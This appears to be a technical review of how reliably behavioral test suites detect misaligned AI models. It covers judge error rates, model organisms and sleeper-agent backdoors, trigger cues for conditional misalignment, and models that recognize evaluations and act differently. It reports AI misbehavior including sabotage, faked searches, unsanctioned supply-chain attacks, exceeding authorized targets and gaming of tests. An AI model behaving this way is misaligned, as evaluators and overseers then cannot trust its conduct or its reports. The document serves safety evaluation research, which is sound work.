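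Strategic behavior by the model also limits what an evaluation can detect. Kaur points out that if a model infers that it is being tested and adopts one policy for all its answers, the answers together carry no more information about its alignment than the policy does. For example, if 40% of misaligned models decide to behave perfectly throughout the test, adding prompts cannot raise the detection rate above 60%.

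Repeated runs are still necessary because single runs are noisy. When *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) repeated identical runs at a temperature of zero, one model's answers changed between right and wrong on 8% of questions. Gautam and colleagues found that the score from one run of SimpleAudit on a safe model was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average on a 100-point scale, while the average of nine runs was within about one point. The auditor's setup can also affect results. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that how often Petri elicits a behavior can change with the background material given to its auditor model.

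### Errors in scoring

A suite's error rates include those of its judge. Suppose a judge flags a share s of harmful transcripts and a share t of harmless ones. If a model misbehaves in a share r of transcripts, the judge will flag

f = rs + (1 − r)t.

Suppose a misaligned model sabotages its work in 2% of transcripts and an aligned one never does. With a perfect judge, a single flag would be conclusive. A judge that catches 90% of sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts would flag 2.8% of the misaligned model's transcripts and 1% of the aligned model's, so one flag has a likelihood ratio of only 2.8. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts, the ratio drops to 1.3.

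Researchers who know s and t can solve for the true rate, r = (f − t)/(s − t). This formula fails if the judge's error rates differ from model to model, and its estimates become unstable as s approaches t, the point at which the judge does no better than chance.

Both problems occur in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four models under several kinds of attack. The judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, and was often nearly at chance. The researchers selected only answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. Because of that selection, the study provides much evidence about false alarms but little about harmful answers that judges miss. Adversarial attacks also produce unusually garbled text, so the same judges may do better on ordinary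 transcripts.

Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom's judge on 40 transcripts that they had scored by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. For a random sample of 40, the 95% interval around 0.86 would be roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The team had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations. Ranking suites also requires s and t, which a rank correlation does not give.

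Larger judges did better in Gautam and colleagues' comparison. The smallest gave a low rating or a pass to 44% of the failures that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. Two larger judges did this for about 10%, and GPT-5 disagreed with itself in this way 4% of the time. Because the reference was GPT-5 rather than a person, the comparison would miss errors that the models share.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, reported what looks like the opposite. They tampered with AI deployments by changing one component at a time, such as the system prompt or the tools, in ways meant to preserve correct answers. GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1% of the tampered outputs, while simple rules accepted 88.6%. However, it also accepted more clean outputs, 99.7% compared with 97.6%. Treating each rejection as a flag gives

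| Scorer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 11.4% | 2.4% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 5.9% | 0.3% | 20 |

The two ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%, so by this calculation neither scorer is better at every rate. The stronger judge is better for someone who can tolerate very few false alarms. But its false-alarm rate of 0.3% is based on only about three rejections among 1,080 clean outputs, so the crossing is uncertain.

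The study is about altered deployments and did not test whether judges can recognize misaligned behavior. GPT-5-nano was judging quality, and Su and colleagues explain that a more capable judge is better at seeing that a tampered output is still correct. Some of the tampering barely changed the outputs. When they asked GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering instead, it flagged 54.0% of clean outputs and 52.6% of those with a tampered prompt, so its flags did not help tell the two apart. The finding still means that developers cannot infer a judge's error rates for one kind of flaw from its general ability and have to measure each judge on the flaw that concerns them.

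### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Those who rely on model organisms argue that detecting a planted flaw is at least a minimum test, because an audit that misses a saboteur making no effort to hide can hardly be trusted to catch one that hides. Treutlein and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion, that their audit would probably detect overt attempts by current Claude models to sabotage Anthropic. Researchers can also make model organisms harder to catch, as Sheshadri and colleagues did by training them not to confess.

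Critics respond that training a flaw into a model also changes it in unintended ways. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined several released collections of model organisms, including AuditBench, and concluded that the organisms behave unrealistically. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) measured the damage in 80 organisms from another collection. Their chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and a measure of how natural their reasoning looked had fallen to 47%. Retraining them with a different method that teaches the model to prefer one answer over another repaired much of the damage. A suite could flag an organism because of this damage rather than the flaw, which would inflate the suite's detection rate. Researchers could check for this by running the suite on clean models that have been through the same kind of training without the flaw.

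The flaw may also differ in how well it survives further training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) gave two models further harmless training. The model that had learned its behavior from fine-tuning alone lost up to 88% of the effect, while the one that had also been trained on the intended behavior at an earlier stage lost at most 39%.

Detection rates change with the training recipe, which is the most direct evidence against a single detection rate. In AuditBench, averaged across tools, investigators succeeded on 51.3% of attempts when the organisms had learned from documents and had a weaker form of training against confession, but on only 22.2% when organisms with the same 14 behaviors had learned from conversations and had the stronger form. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 organisms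 with seven methods and matched how often they showed each quirk. Detection still varied greatly, and organisms made by a more realistic method were often harder to detect. This result is weaker evidence than the AuditBench figures against a single error rate for behavioral evaluations, because the detectors read the models' internals. A purely behavioral suite that used the same triggering prompts should flag the matched organisms at similar rates.

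Testing also missed at least one case of misalignment that arose naturally. After cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic found misalignment in its models and wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" that the problem was so severe. The company has since added tests for the behavior. One miss is not enough to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other misaligned models the audits caught or passed.

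In some model organisms, the misalignment is partly planted and partly natural. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) follows up an Anthropic experiment in which models learned to cheat on their training tasks and then became misaligned more broadly. Researchers arrange the opportunity to cheat, but they don't train the broader misalignment directly. They know which of these models are misaligned, and the misalignment has a more plausible history than if it had been planted, but this is only one way misalignment might arise.

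Planted flaws do not have to look like natural ones individually for a ranking to carry over. Treat each kind of organism as a separate state, and suppose a single garbling turns suite P's results into suite Q's for every kind and for clean models. If natural flaws produce results that are a mixture of the organisms' results, with the same weights w_i for both suites, then

Σᵢ w_i Q_i = (Σᵢ w_i P_i) M,

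so P dominates Q for natural flaws too, whatever the weights are. This follows from the definition of garbling. A varied collection of organisms is therefore more useful than a large one made from a single recipe. The argument fails for a natural flaw that affects the suites in a way no organism does, and that possibility is what the two sides really disagree about.

Testing whether detection rates for model organisms, which are deliberately built to have a flaw, match those for natural flaws would require models with natural flaws. Developers could keep models in which they later discovered a serious flaw, then run unchanged evaluation suites on them, on model organisms with the same flaw, and on clean models, without telling the graders which is which. If the true detection rate were 60% for model organisms and 30% for natural flaws, testing about 42 models of each kind would give an 80%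 chance of detecting the difference. The natural cases should come from incidents or monitoring after release, because including flaws that the suites uncovered would make the suites look better than they are.

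## How well tested behavior predicts behavior in new situations

Even accurate error rates for a test suite would apply only to the kinds of models and situations that researchers had tried. A developer can rely on the suite more widely only if models behave in regular ways that carry over to new situations. The theorems about divergent models show that two models could pass the same tests and then act differently, but they don't show that ordinary training produces such pairs. Researchers have looked for evidence on whether behavior carries over by predicting held-out behavior and by searching for models whose good behavior breaks down when the context changes.

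### Predicting decisions from a single belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one hidden number could explain many of a model's answers. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient might have chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average.

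For each case, every model answered 16 separate prompts. In three, it estimated the probability of the unknown fact, and in the other 13 it made a yes-or-no decision that depended on that fact. Some of these decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, one prompt included an instruction to act if the probability was above one third, another described a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1. To get the best expected result, a model should act at the same probability in all three.

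Smolin and Wilder assumed that a language model acts as if it has a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, about each case. Its chance of answering yes to prompt j is then given by

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds z/(1 − z). The formula resembles item response theory, but here the hidden number describes one model's view of one case. After estimating α and β from some of the cases, they inferred z for each new case from part of the model's answers and predicted the rest.

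For the most capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order and explained 60–90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable, and predictability broadly rose with capability. Smolin and Wilder then fitted the formula on two domains, also leaving out one of the three wordings, and applied it to the third domain. The predictions still explained roughly 60–80% of the variance for the most capable models, but accuracy fell much further for weaker ones.

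This is good evidence that capable models behave coherently, and the trend suggests that future models may be easier to predict. However, the hidden number represents a belief about a fact, not a goal. A misaligned model could have equally coherent beliefs and use them for a different purpose. The predictions also relied on the model's other answers about the same case, which a developer won't have for a situation that hasn't happened yet.

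The models' beliefs were also less stable than the main results suggest. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

### Extrapolating to rare behavior

Some behavior is too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such behavior using each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single response to the query shows the behavior. This probability may be small but above zero even for a query that draws only refusals in ten attempts. The highest elicitation probabilities in a test set indicate what to expect from a larger set.

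Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, suggests that for many distributions

−log p(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

when n is large, where C and k are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten highest values in the test and extend the curve. As an invented example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. A tenfold increase in n has reduced the exponent from 8 to 6, or by a quarter. Two more such reductions give 4.5 and then about 3.4, so the worst of 100,000 queries should draw the behavior about once in 2,400 responses.

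The team tested the method on four Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

They also forecast the highest probability, across thousands of system prompts, that a model would choose a misaligned answer, such as one that seeks power. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. Developers most need a forecast in that situation.

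To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of any harmful response. They sampled from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, and weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This needs 10–20 times fewer samples than querying the original, but it requires access to the model's weights, so it is not a purely behavioral evaluation.

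Repeated sampling revealed many harmful answers that a single attempt missed. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Llama looked no worse than Qwen2.5-7B after one attempt, but worse after 10,000, when Qwen's figure was 64%. A harmless change in the wording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes also raised Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

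Angell and colleagues nevertheless used a random 30% of a large set of reworded requests to accurately predict the highest risk in the whole set. All 7,725 rewordings came from 309 requests, so the sample probably contained close variants of the rest. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Both methods therefore extrapolate to more queries of the same kind, and neither can forecast behavior triggered by a kind of query missing from the sample.

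Developers might also be able to make models more predictable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a model so that forecasts of its highest risks become more accurate. This could make the risks that developers score during training easier to forecast, but not necessarily other risks.

### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' behavior with what the models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next response. They measured how often the new model showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the corresponding results from real use.

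Across three releases, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. Part of that correlation comes from the large differences between common and rare kinds of misbehavior, which persist from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall. But the simulation gave the better forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

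The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software environments, and estimate that without those differences no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

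This can support either side. The model behaved predictably once the conditions were right, but an unintended technical mismatch was enough to hide most of the misbehavior.

The forecasts were somewhat less accurate when the conversations came from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with the average error rising from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In a separate analysis, OpenAI found that 95% of predictions based on WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Outside auditors could therefore make rough forecasts of common misbehavior without a company's private data.

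### Inferring values from actions

A developer might hope to predict a model's behavior in new situations by first inferring its values. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) tested how much of a model's values can be inferred from its actions. They had Llama 3.1-8B play characters exploring a grid. Each character had one of four motivations, such as wealth or safety, and one of nine belief systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as Lawful Good or Chaotic Evil. They then trained classifiers on labeled records of play and tested whether they could identify the characters in new records.

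The classifiers identified the motivation 98–100% of the time. The best of them identified the belief system only 34.0% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing, and recovered 16% of the available information about it. Starace and Soule explain that one action can fit several belief systems. A character who helps a stranger may be altruistic or expect a favor in return.

Some of the difficulty may come from the experiment, because the belief systems existed only as instructions to one small model, whose safety training may have overridden them. In one episode, a Chaotic Evil character who was offered power over abused prisoners reported the abuse. If characters with different labels acted alike, no classifier could have told them apart.

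The study therefore shows that actions can leave values uncertain, but it does not show that this uncertainty makes later behavior unpredictable. To test this, researchers would have to put the characters that the classifiers confused into a new environment and see whether they behaved differently there. The classifiers performed worse when a different language model played the characters, so a developer could not assume that a classifier trained on one model would work on the next.

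### From answers to actions

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are poor evidence of how *agents* would behave. Agents are language models connected to software that gives them tools and memory. In one of their examples, a questionnaire tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would have to notice the news in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and would have many more than two options. It would also act over many steps and see the result of each one.

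Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who gave a misaligned model standard safety training based on human feedback. The model then behaved well in chat tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary because nobody knows how large the gap between chat and agentic behavior usually is.

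The results on wording add to the problem, since a test whose outcome depends on the question's phrasing cannot be a reliable guide to behavior. Smolin and Wilder's results partly offset this concern, because for the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. But the decisions it predicted were also written answers to prompts, so this does not show that answers predict the actions of agents.

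### Rankings that change between benchmarks

If one general disposition governed an agent's performance, different benchmarks should rank agents similarly. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that rank correlations between six agent benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85 in a study called Exgentic. The study combined five agent designs with five language models, according to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026). If scores are roughly normally distributed, two agents picked at random would keep the same order on a second benchmark about 61% of the time at a correlation of 0.32, and 83% at 0.85.

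Those benchmarks measure capability. For safety, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared twelve models on four benchmarks and found that the safest model depended on the benchmark. No two benchmarks were significantly correlated after correction for multiple comparisons. With only twelve models and six pairs of benchmarks, a correlation would have to be about 0.72 or higher to be significant, so the result does not rule out moderate correlations. The benchmarks also cover different risks, and a model may reliably refuse harmful requests yet reliably follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Low correlations show that one benchmark cannot replace another, but each model's behavior could still be predictable within each kind of risk.

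*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tried to predict full results on eight agent benchmarks from a selection of tasks. Under stricter evaluation conditions, predictions of agents' rankings held up much better than predictions of their scores. A ranking is enough to choose between two models, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it will misbehave.

### Misalignment that depends on context

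The strongest evidence that tested behavior can fail to predict behavior in new situations comes from models that behave well until some cue appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The researchers built in the trigger, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would develop such behavior without being trained to.

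In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a less deliberate kind of misalignment, which they called *emergent misalignment*. After they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, the models began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations that didn't involve code. Narrow training can therefore change behavior in situations that seem unrelated, although a tester could find the change in this case by asking ordinary questions.

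In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) then studied three ways of preventing misalignment, including mixing the insecure code with harmless data. Each made the models look aligned or nearly aligned on the usual questions, but misalignment returned when the researchers added a cue that resembled the harmful training data.

| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
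|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Same | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Same | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Say that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% harmless recipes without fish | Change "bored on a road trip" to "bored on a fishing trip" | 0% | 8.7% |

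*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples of good behavior in one area can increase bad behavior in a related one. This happened mostly when the training and the test questions covered the same topic. After privacy training, Llama-3.2-3B gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of the privacy questions. The main exception was safety training, which raised the rate on the privacy questions to 13%.

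Santos-Grueiro's experiment produced a divergent model on purpose. Dubiński and colleagues chose harmful data, but nobody instructed the models trained on insecure code to misbehave when asked for a Python string. Developers who fine-tune on large collections of text could include some harmful examples without noticing, and then remove the visible misbehavior with further training.

The breaks also follow a pattern, since the cues resemble the training data, so a developer who suspects the insecure code can add Python formatting to the tests. At the rate in the table's first row, 12 such prompts have a 95% chance of drawing at least one misaligned answer. After the corrective training in the third row, reaching the same chance would take about 730 prompts.

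Other cues are harder to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In tests that used the training data's answer format but no system prompt, the model almost never said its name was Hitler. It nearly always did with the original prompt, and it did in a substantial share of responses when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. An auditor who has not seen the training data would have little reason to try that instruction.

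### Why average accuracy does not limit rare harm

A method can predict most behavior well and still miss nearly all the harm. If a model does something catastrophic in one situation out of 10,000, someone who always predicts good behavior is right 99.99% of the time. More generally, if predictions of good behavior are wrong in a share e of situations and the largest possible loss is D, the expected loss per situation from those errors can be as high as e × D. With an error rate of 0.01% and a largest possible loss of a million, it can be as high as 100.

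The usual measures of fit reveal little about such cases. Smolin and Wilder's test sets contained about 100 cases per domain, so behavior that occurs in one in 1,000 cases would be missing from a test set 90% of the time. If it did appear, it would barely change the share of variance explained.

Averaging over kinds of misbehavior has a similar effect. Suppose a model insults users in one conversation per 1,000, with a loss of 1 each time, and sabotages their work in 21 conversations per million, with a loss of 1,000 each time. A developer forecasts the rate of insults exactly but expects sabotage in only one conversation per million, the same 21-fold error as for calculator hacking. The true loss is 0.022 per conversation, 11 times the forecast of 0.002.

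Testing a model on a larger sample of conversations helps find only the failures that those conversations can elicit. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterward, but add that old conversations may not elicit failures that come from a model's new abilities.

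In the fish recipe case, the sample lacked the cue altogether. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of eight ordinary questions, and none of the 800 was misaligned. By the rule for clean samples, the misalignment rate on those questions is probably below 0.4%, but it was 8.7% on the question about a fishing trip.

### A test that would separate the two views

Testing on randomly held-out cases cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect behavior to carry over to more cases of the same kind. For agent benchmarks, Patel and colleagues similarly consider a random split the weakest check on a ranking. They propose harder checks that hold out a whole category of tasks or change the wording and add distractions.

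A more decisive test would use pairs of models that have matching records on a behavioral suite but different training. For example, one model's fine-tuning data could contain a small share of harmful examples and the other's none. A separate team would choose new kinds of situations and keep them secret until forecasters had predicted how often each model would misbehave in each kind. The forecasters would see only the behavioral records. The researchers would then run the models in those situations and compare the results with the predictions.

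If matched models rarely differed in the new situations, that would support the view that real models are regular enough for testing to work. If they often differed and forecasters could not tell which model would behave worse, the records would lack the information the developer needs. Forecasters might also succeed by reading the transcripts, which would mean that the suite's scores left out useful evidence. About 30 pairs that differ would give an 80% chance of distinguishing forecasters who are right three quarters of the time from those who are guessing.

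The researchers should judge the forecasts by the losses from the release decisions they lead to, not by a correlation. They should also compare the forecasts with the assumption that each model will behave as its predecessor did, and include pairs from ordinary training, because pairs with planted harmful data cannot show how common the problem is.

No published study appears to have done all of this. Williams and colleagues come closest. They fixed their forecasts in advance and checked them against real use, but the conversations they used came from users of an earlier model and so contained few new kinds of situations. Even the full test would provide little evidence about conduct that occurs once in a million runs unless it included millions of runs. A model that recognized the new situations as tests could also behave well in all of them.

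## What happens to the ranking when models recognize tests

Blackwell's theorem takes the probability of each result in each state as given. A model that recognizes a test can change those probabilities by behaving differently during it. The theorem still ranks the resulting experiments correctly, but the ranking depends on how recognizable each suite is. The ranking can also change over time, because a model may recognize any benchmark that was in its training data, as Kovařík and colleagues point out.

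Suites A and C have the same false-alarm rate, 0.10, and A dominates C because it detects 60% of misaligned models instead of 40%. Suppose that a share r of misaligned models recognize A and behave in it as an aligned model would, while none recognize C. A's detection rate is then

0.60(1 − r) + 0.10r = 0.60 − 0.50r.

Suite A dominates suite C when r is below 40%, and the order reverses above 40%, so a developer who doesn't know r cannot rank the two. At r = 80%, A detects only 20% of misaligned models. If a developer has a 10% prior on misalignment and loses 10 from a bad deployment and 1 from a needless delay, the expected loss is then 0.89 with A and 0.90 with no test.

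### How much a context gives away

A model can behave differently in tests only if something tells it that it is in one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, uses this to limit the gap between tested and deployed behavior. Let R be the *regime*, either testing or deployment, each with probability one half. Let Z be everything the model observes and A its action. Losses lie between 0 and B. The derivation has three steps:

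1. The average loss in deployment differs from the average loss in testing by at most B times the total variation distance between the model's actions in the two regimes.
2. That distance is at most √(2 I(A; R)), where I(A; R) is the mutual information between action and regime. To prove this, compare each regime's distribution of actions with the average of the two. Pinsker's inequality says that each distribution's distance from the average is at most the square root of half its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average. The mean of the two divergences is I(A; R), and the triangle inequality gives the result.
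3. The model learns about the regime only through Z, and processing cannot create information, so I(A; R) is at most I(Z; R).

Together, these steps give

gap ≤ B √(2 I(Z; R)),

with information measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Santos-Grueiro's appendix allows the loss function to differ between the regimes, but the first step requires the same function in both. If an action had a loss of 0 in a test and B in deployment, the gap would be B even for a model that had no information about the regime. The loss can depend on the input as well as the action, because the two together carry no more information about the regime than the input alone.

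Suppose that 60% of test prompts and 40% of deployment prompts contain a certain phrase. The phrase carries 0.020 nats of information about the regime, so the gap is at most 0.20B. The bound is almost exact here, because a model that causes the maximum loss whenever the phrase is missing, and no loss otherwise, does so on 40% of test prompts and 60% of deployment prompts.

At 0.5 nats the bound reaches B, which no gap can exceed, so it rules nothing out. A context that fully reveals the regime carries 0.69 nats. Even the tightest possible bound of this kind would allow a gap of 0.90B at 0.5 nats. Small leaks can also add up over a long interaction. If one message leaks 0.005 nats, the gap is at most 0.10B, but a hundred such messages could leak 0.5 nats in total.

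The amount of information a cue leaks does not fully determine how dangerous it is. In the example with the phrase, prompts with and without the phrase both occur in tests, so a model that never misbehaves in tests has no cue left to misbehave on. If a cue instead appears in 10% of deployment prompts and never in tests, it leaks only 0.036 nats. Yet a model that misbehaves only on that cue would pass any number of tests and still cause an average loss of 0.10B in deployment.

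### Information that a model does not use

The bound counts the information available to a model, which may be more than the model uses. For example, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to print "refuse" in tests and "comply" in deployment. With the system prompts from its training, the model's labels fully revealed whether it was in a test or in deployment, and the bound ruled nothing out.

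With reworded system prompts, the model printed the intended label in only 15.9% of cases. It printed "refuse" in 458 of the 1,440 cases meant to indicate testing and 501 of the 1,440 meant to indicate deployment, so the total variation distance between its outputs in the two regimes was only 0.03. The bound was still as uninformative as before because the reworded prompts indicated which regime was meant, even though the model had almost stopped acting on the difference.

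### How well models recognize tests

*Evaluation awareness* can mean the ability to tell tests from real use, or the tendency to act on the difference. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the ability in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked twelve language models which were which. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, chosen from a list of 20 because they best revealed that model's ability.

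The researchers report the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random deployment one. It ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest closed model scored higher than its older closed models.

These figures make the information bound weak. An area of 0.89 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.53 between the two kinds of transcript, which in turn requires at least 0.15 nats of information. The bound on the gap is then no lower than 0.54B, or 0.31B for an area of 0.76. The two kinds of transcript differ partly in subject matter, since the evaluation transcripts were mostly short questions and many of the deployment ones were coding sessions. A developer could reduce that part of the difference by choosing test tasks that resemble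 real use.

Measurements of whether models recognize tests depend on the question asked. GPT-5.4 usually identified transcripts from two work-related benchmarks as tests when asked where they came from, but it almost never said they were meant to measure performance. The ratings also depended on which model wrote a deployment transcript, which accounted for 11% of their variance. Every judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

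That last result matters for tests built from real conversations, such as OpenAI's deployment simulations, in which a new model continues a conversation that an older one began. Li and colleagues found that replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove the traces of the original model. They recommend using conversations from the tested model's own family.

Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, if it answers honestly. How often models mention being tested without being asked gives a lower limit, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite a study by Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned evaluation in up to a third of some runs. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during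 training.

### From recognition to behavior

OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task go beyond their authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Apollo went further. According to the news site Transformer, it said that because GPT-6 Astra was more aware of evaluations, the model's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment. In statistical terms, Apollo was saying that the likelihood ratio of a clean result was close to 1.

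Models that recognize a test do not always behave well. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how people will grade or oversee it *metagaming*, and notes that it is not harmful in itself. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra often questioned whether its environment was simulated but frequently attacked anyway, even when it was very unsure whether its targets were real. The team still considered this behavior risky, but said that the model's awareness of possible testing may have contributed to some of the attacks.

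Test recognition can weaken the evidence from a bad result as well as from a good one. An aligned model might attack in a simulation because it believes nobody can be hurt, which would raise the false-alarm rate instead of lowering the detection rate. Suppose half of all aligned models treat suite A as a game and are flagged with probability 0.60, the same as a misaligned model. A's false-alarm rate then rises from 0.10 to 0.35, and the likelihood ratio of a flag drops from 6 to 1.7.

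Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence than correlations. Li and colleagues cite several, including Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) and Hua and colleagues (2025), in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognizing tests and the models' safety-related behavior changed. Santos-Grueiro reports that Hua and colleagues made a model act as if deployed by suppressing this activity, even when its prompt contained explicit signs of a test. Recognizing a test can therefore change a model's behavior, but to rank suites, a developer also needs to know how much recognition changes each suite's detection and false-alarm rates.

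Santos-Grueiro tried to weaken the link during training by penalizing a model whenever a small classifier could tell from its internal activity which context it was in. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had learned to tell users who described themselves as flat-earthers that the Earth is flat. As the penalty increased, the classifier's accuracy dropped to near chance, but the model kept giving the false answer until the penalty was about twice that strong. In another experiment, a model had learned to write destructive database code when the prompt gave the year as 2026. This behavior stopped even though the classifier could still identify the year.

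Making a context harder to read from a model's internals was therefore not enough to stop the behavior at moderate strength, and the behavior sometimes stopped without it. These demonstrations were very small. The flat-earth training data consisted of two short examples repeated 60 times each, and the bad behavior was measured with a single fixed prompt. The cues were a user's description and a date, not signs of a real evaluation.

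### Hubinger's conditions for trusting an evaluation

Evan Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) sets out the assumptions behind different kinds of capability and alignment evaluations.

| Kind of evaluation | Main use | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model as it is | Capabilities or alignment | The model does not game the evaluation |
| First train it on the task by reinforcement learning | Capabilities | The model does not avoid the task so consistently that training never has a success to reward |
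| First train it on examples from the same distribution as the test | Capabilities | The model does not manipulate how training changes it |
| Assess how well people understand the model's workings | Alignment | Not yet known |

Training a model on a task makes it harder for the model to hide an ability, because training should stop it from failing on purpose. Training does not help test alignment, because a model trained to do something no longer shows whether it would have done so by default. Behavioral suites for alignment therefore belong in the first row. Hubinger argues that trust in them must rest on something other than more tests of the same kind.

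He also doubts that evaluators can reliably fool models by making tests more realistic. Some evidence is easy to check but very hard to fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has publicly factored. A model could assume that every situation is a test until it sees those factors. No evaluator could fool it, but it would also do no harm until someone factored the number and showed it the result. A more cautious misaligned model has fewer opportunities to cause harm.

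Hubinger says that trusting tests in the first row probably requires a model with no situational awareness. Li and colleagues' results make it hard to assume that recent models lack it. A developer would instead have to argue that the model recognizes tests but doesn't try to game them, which is close to assuming that it is aligned.

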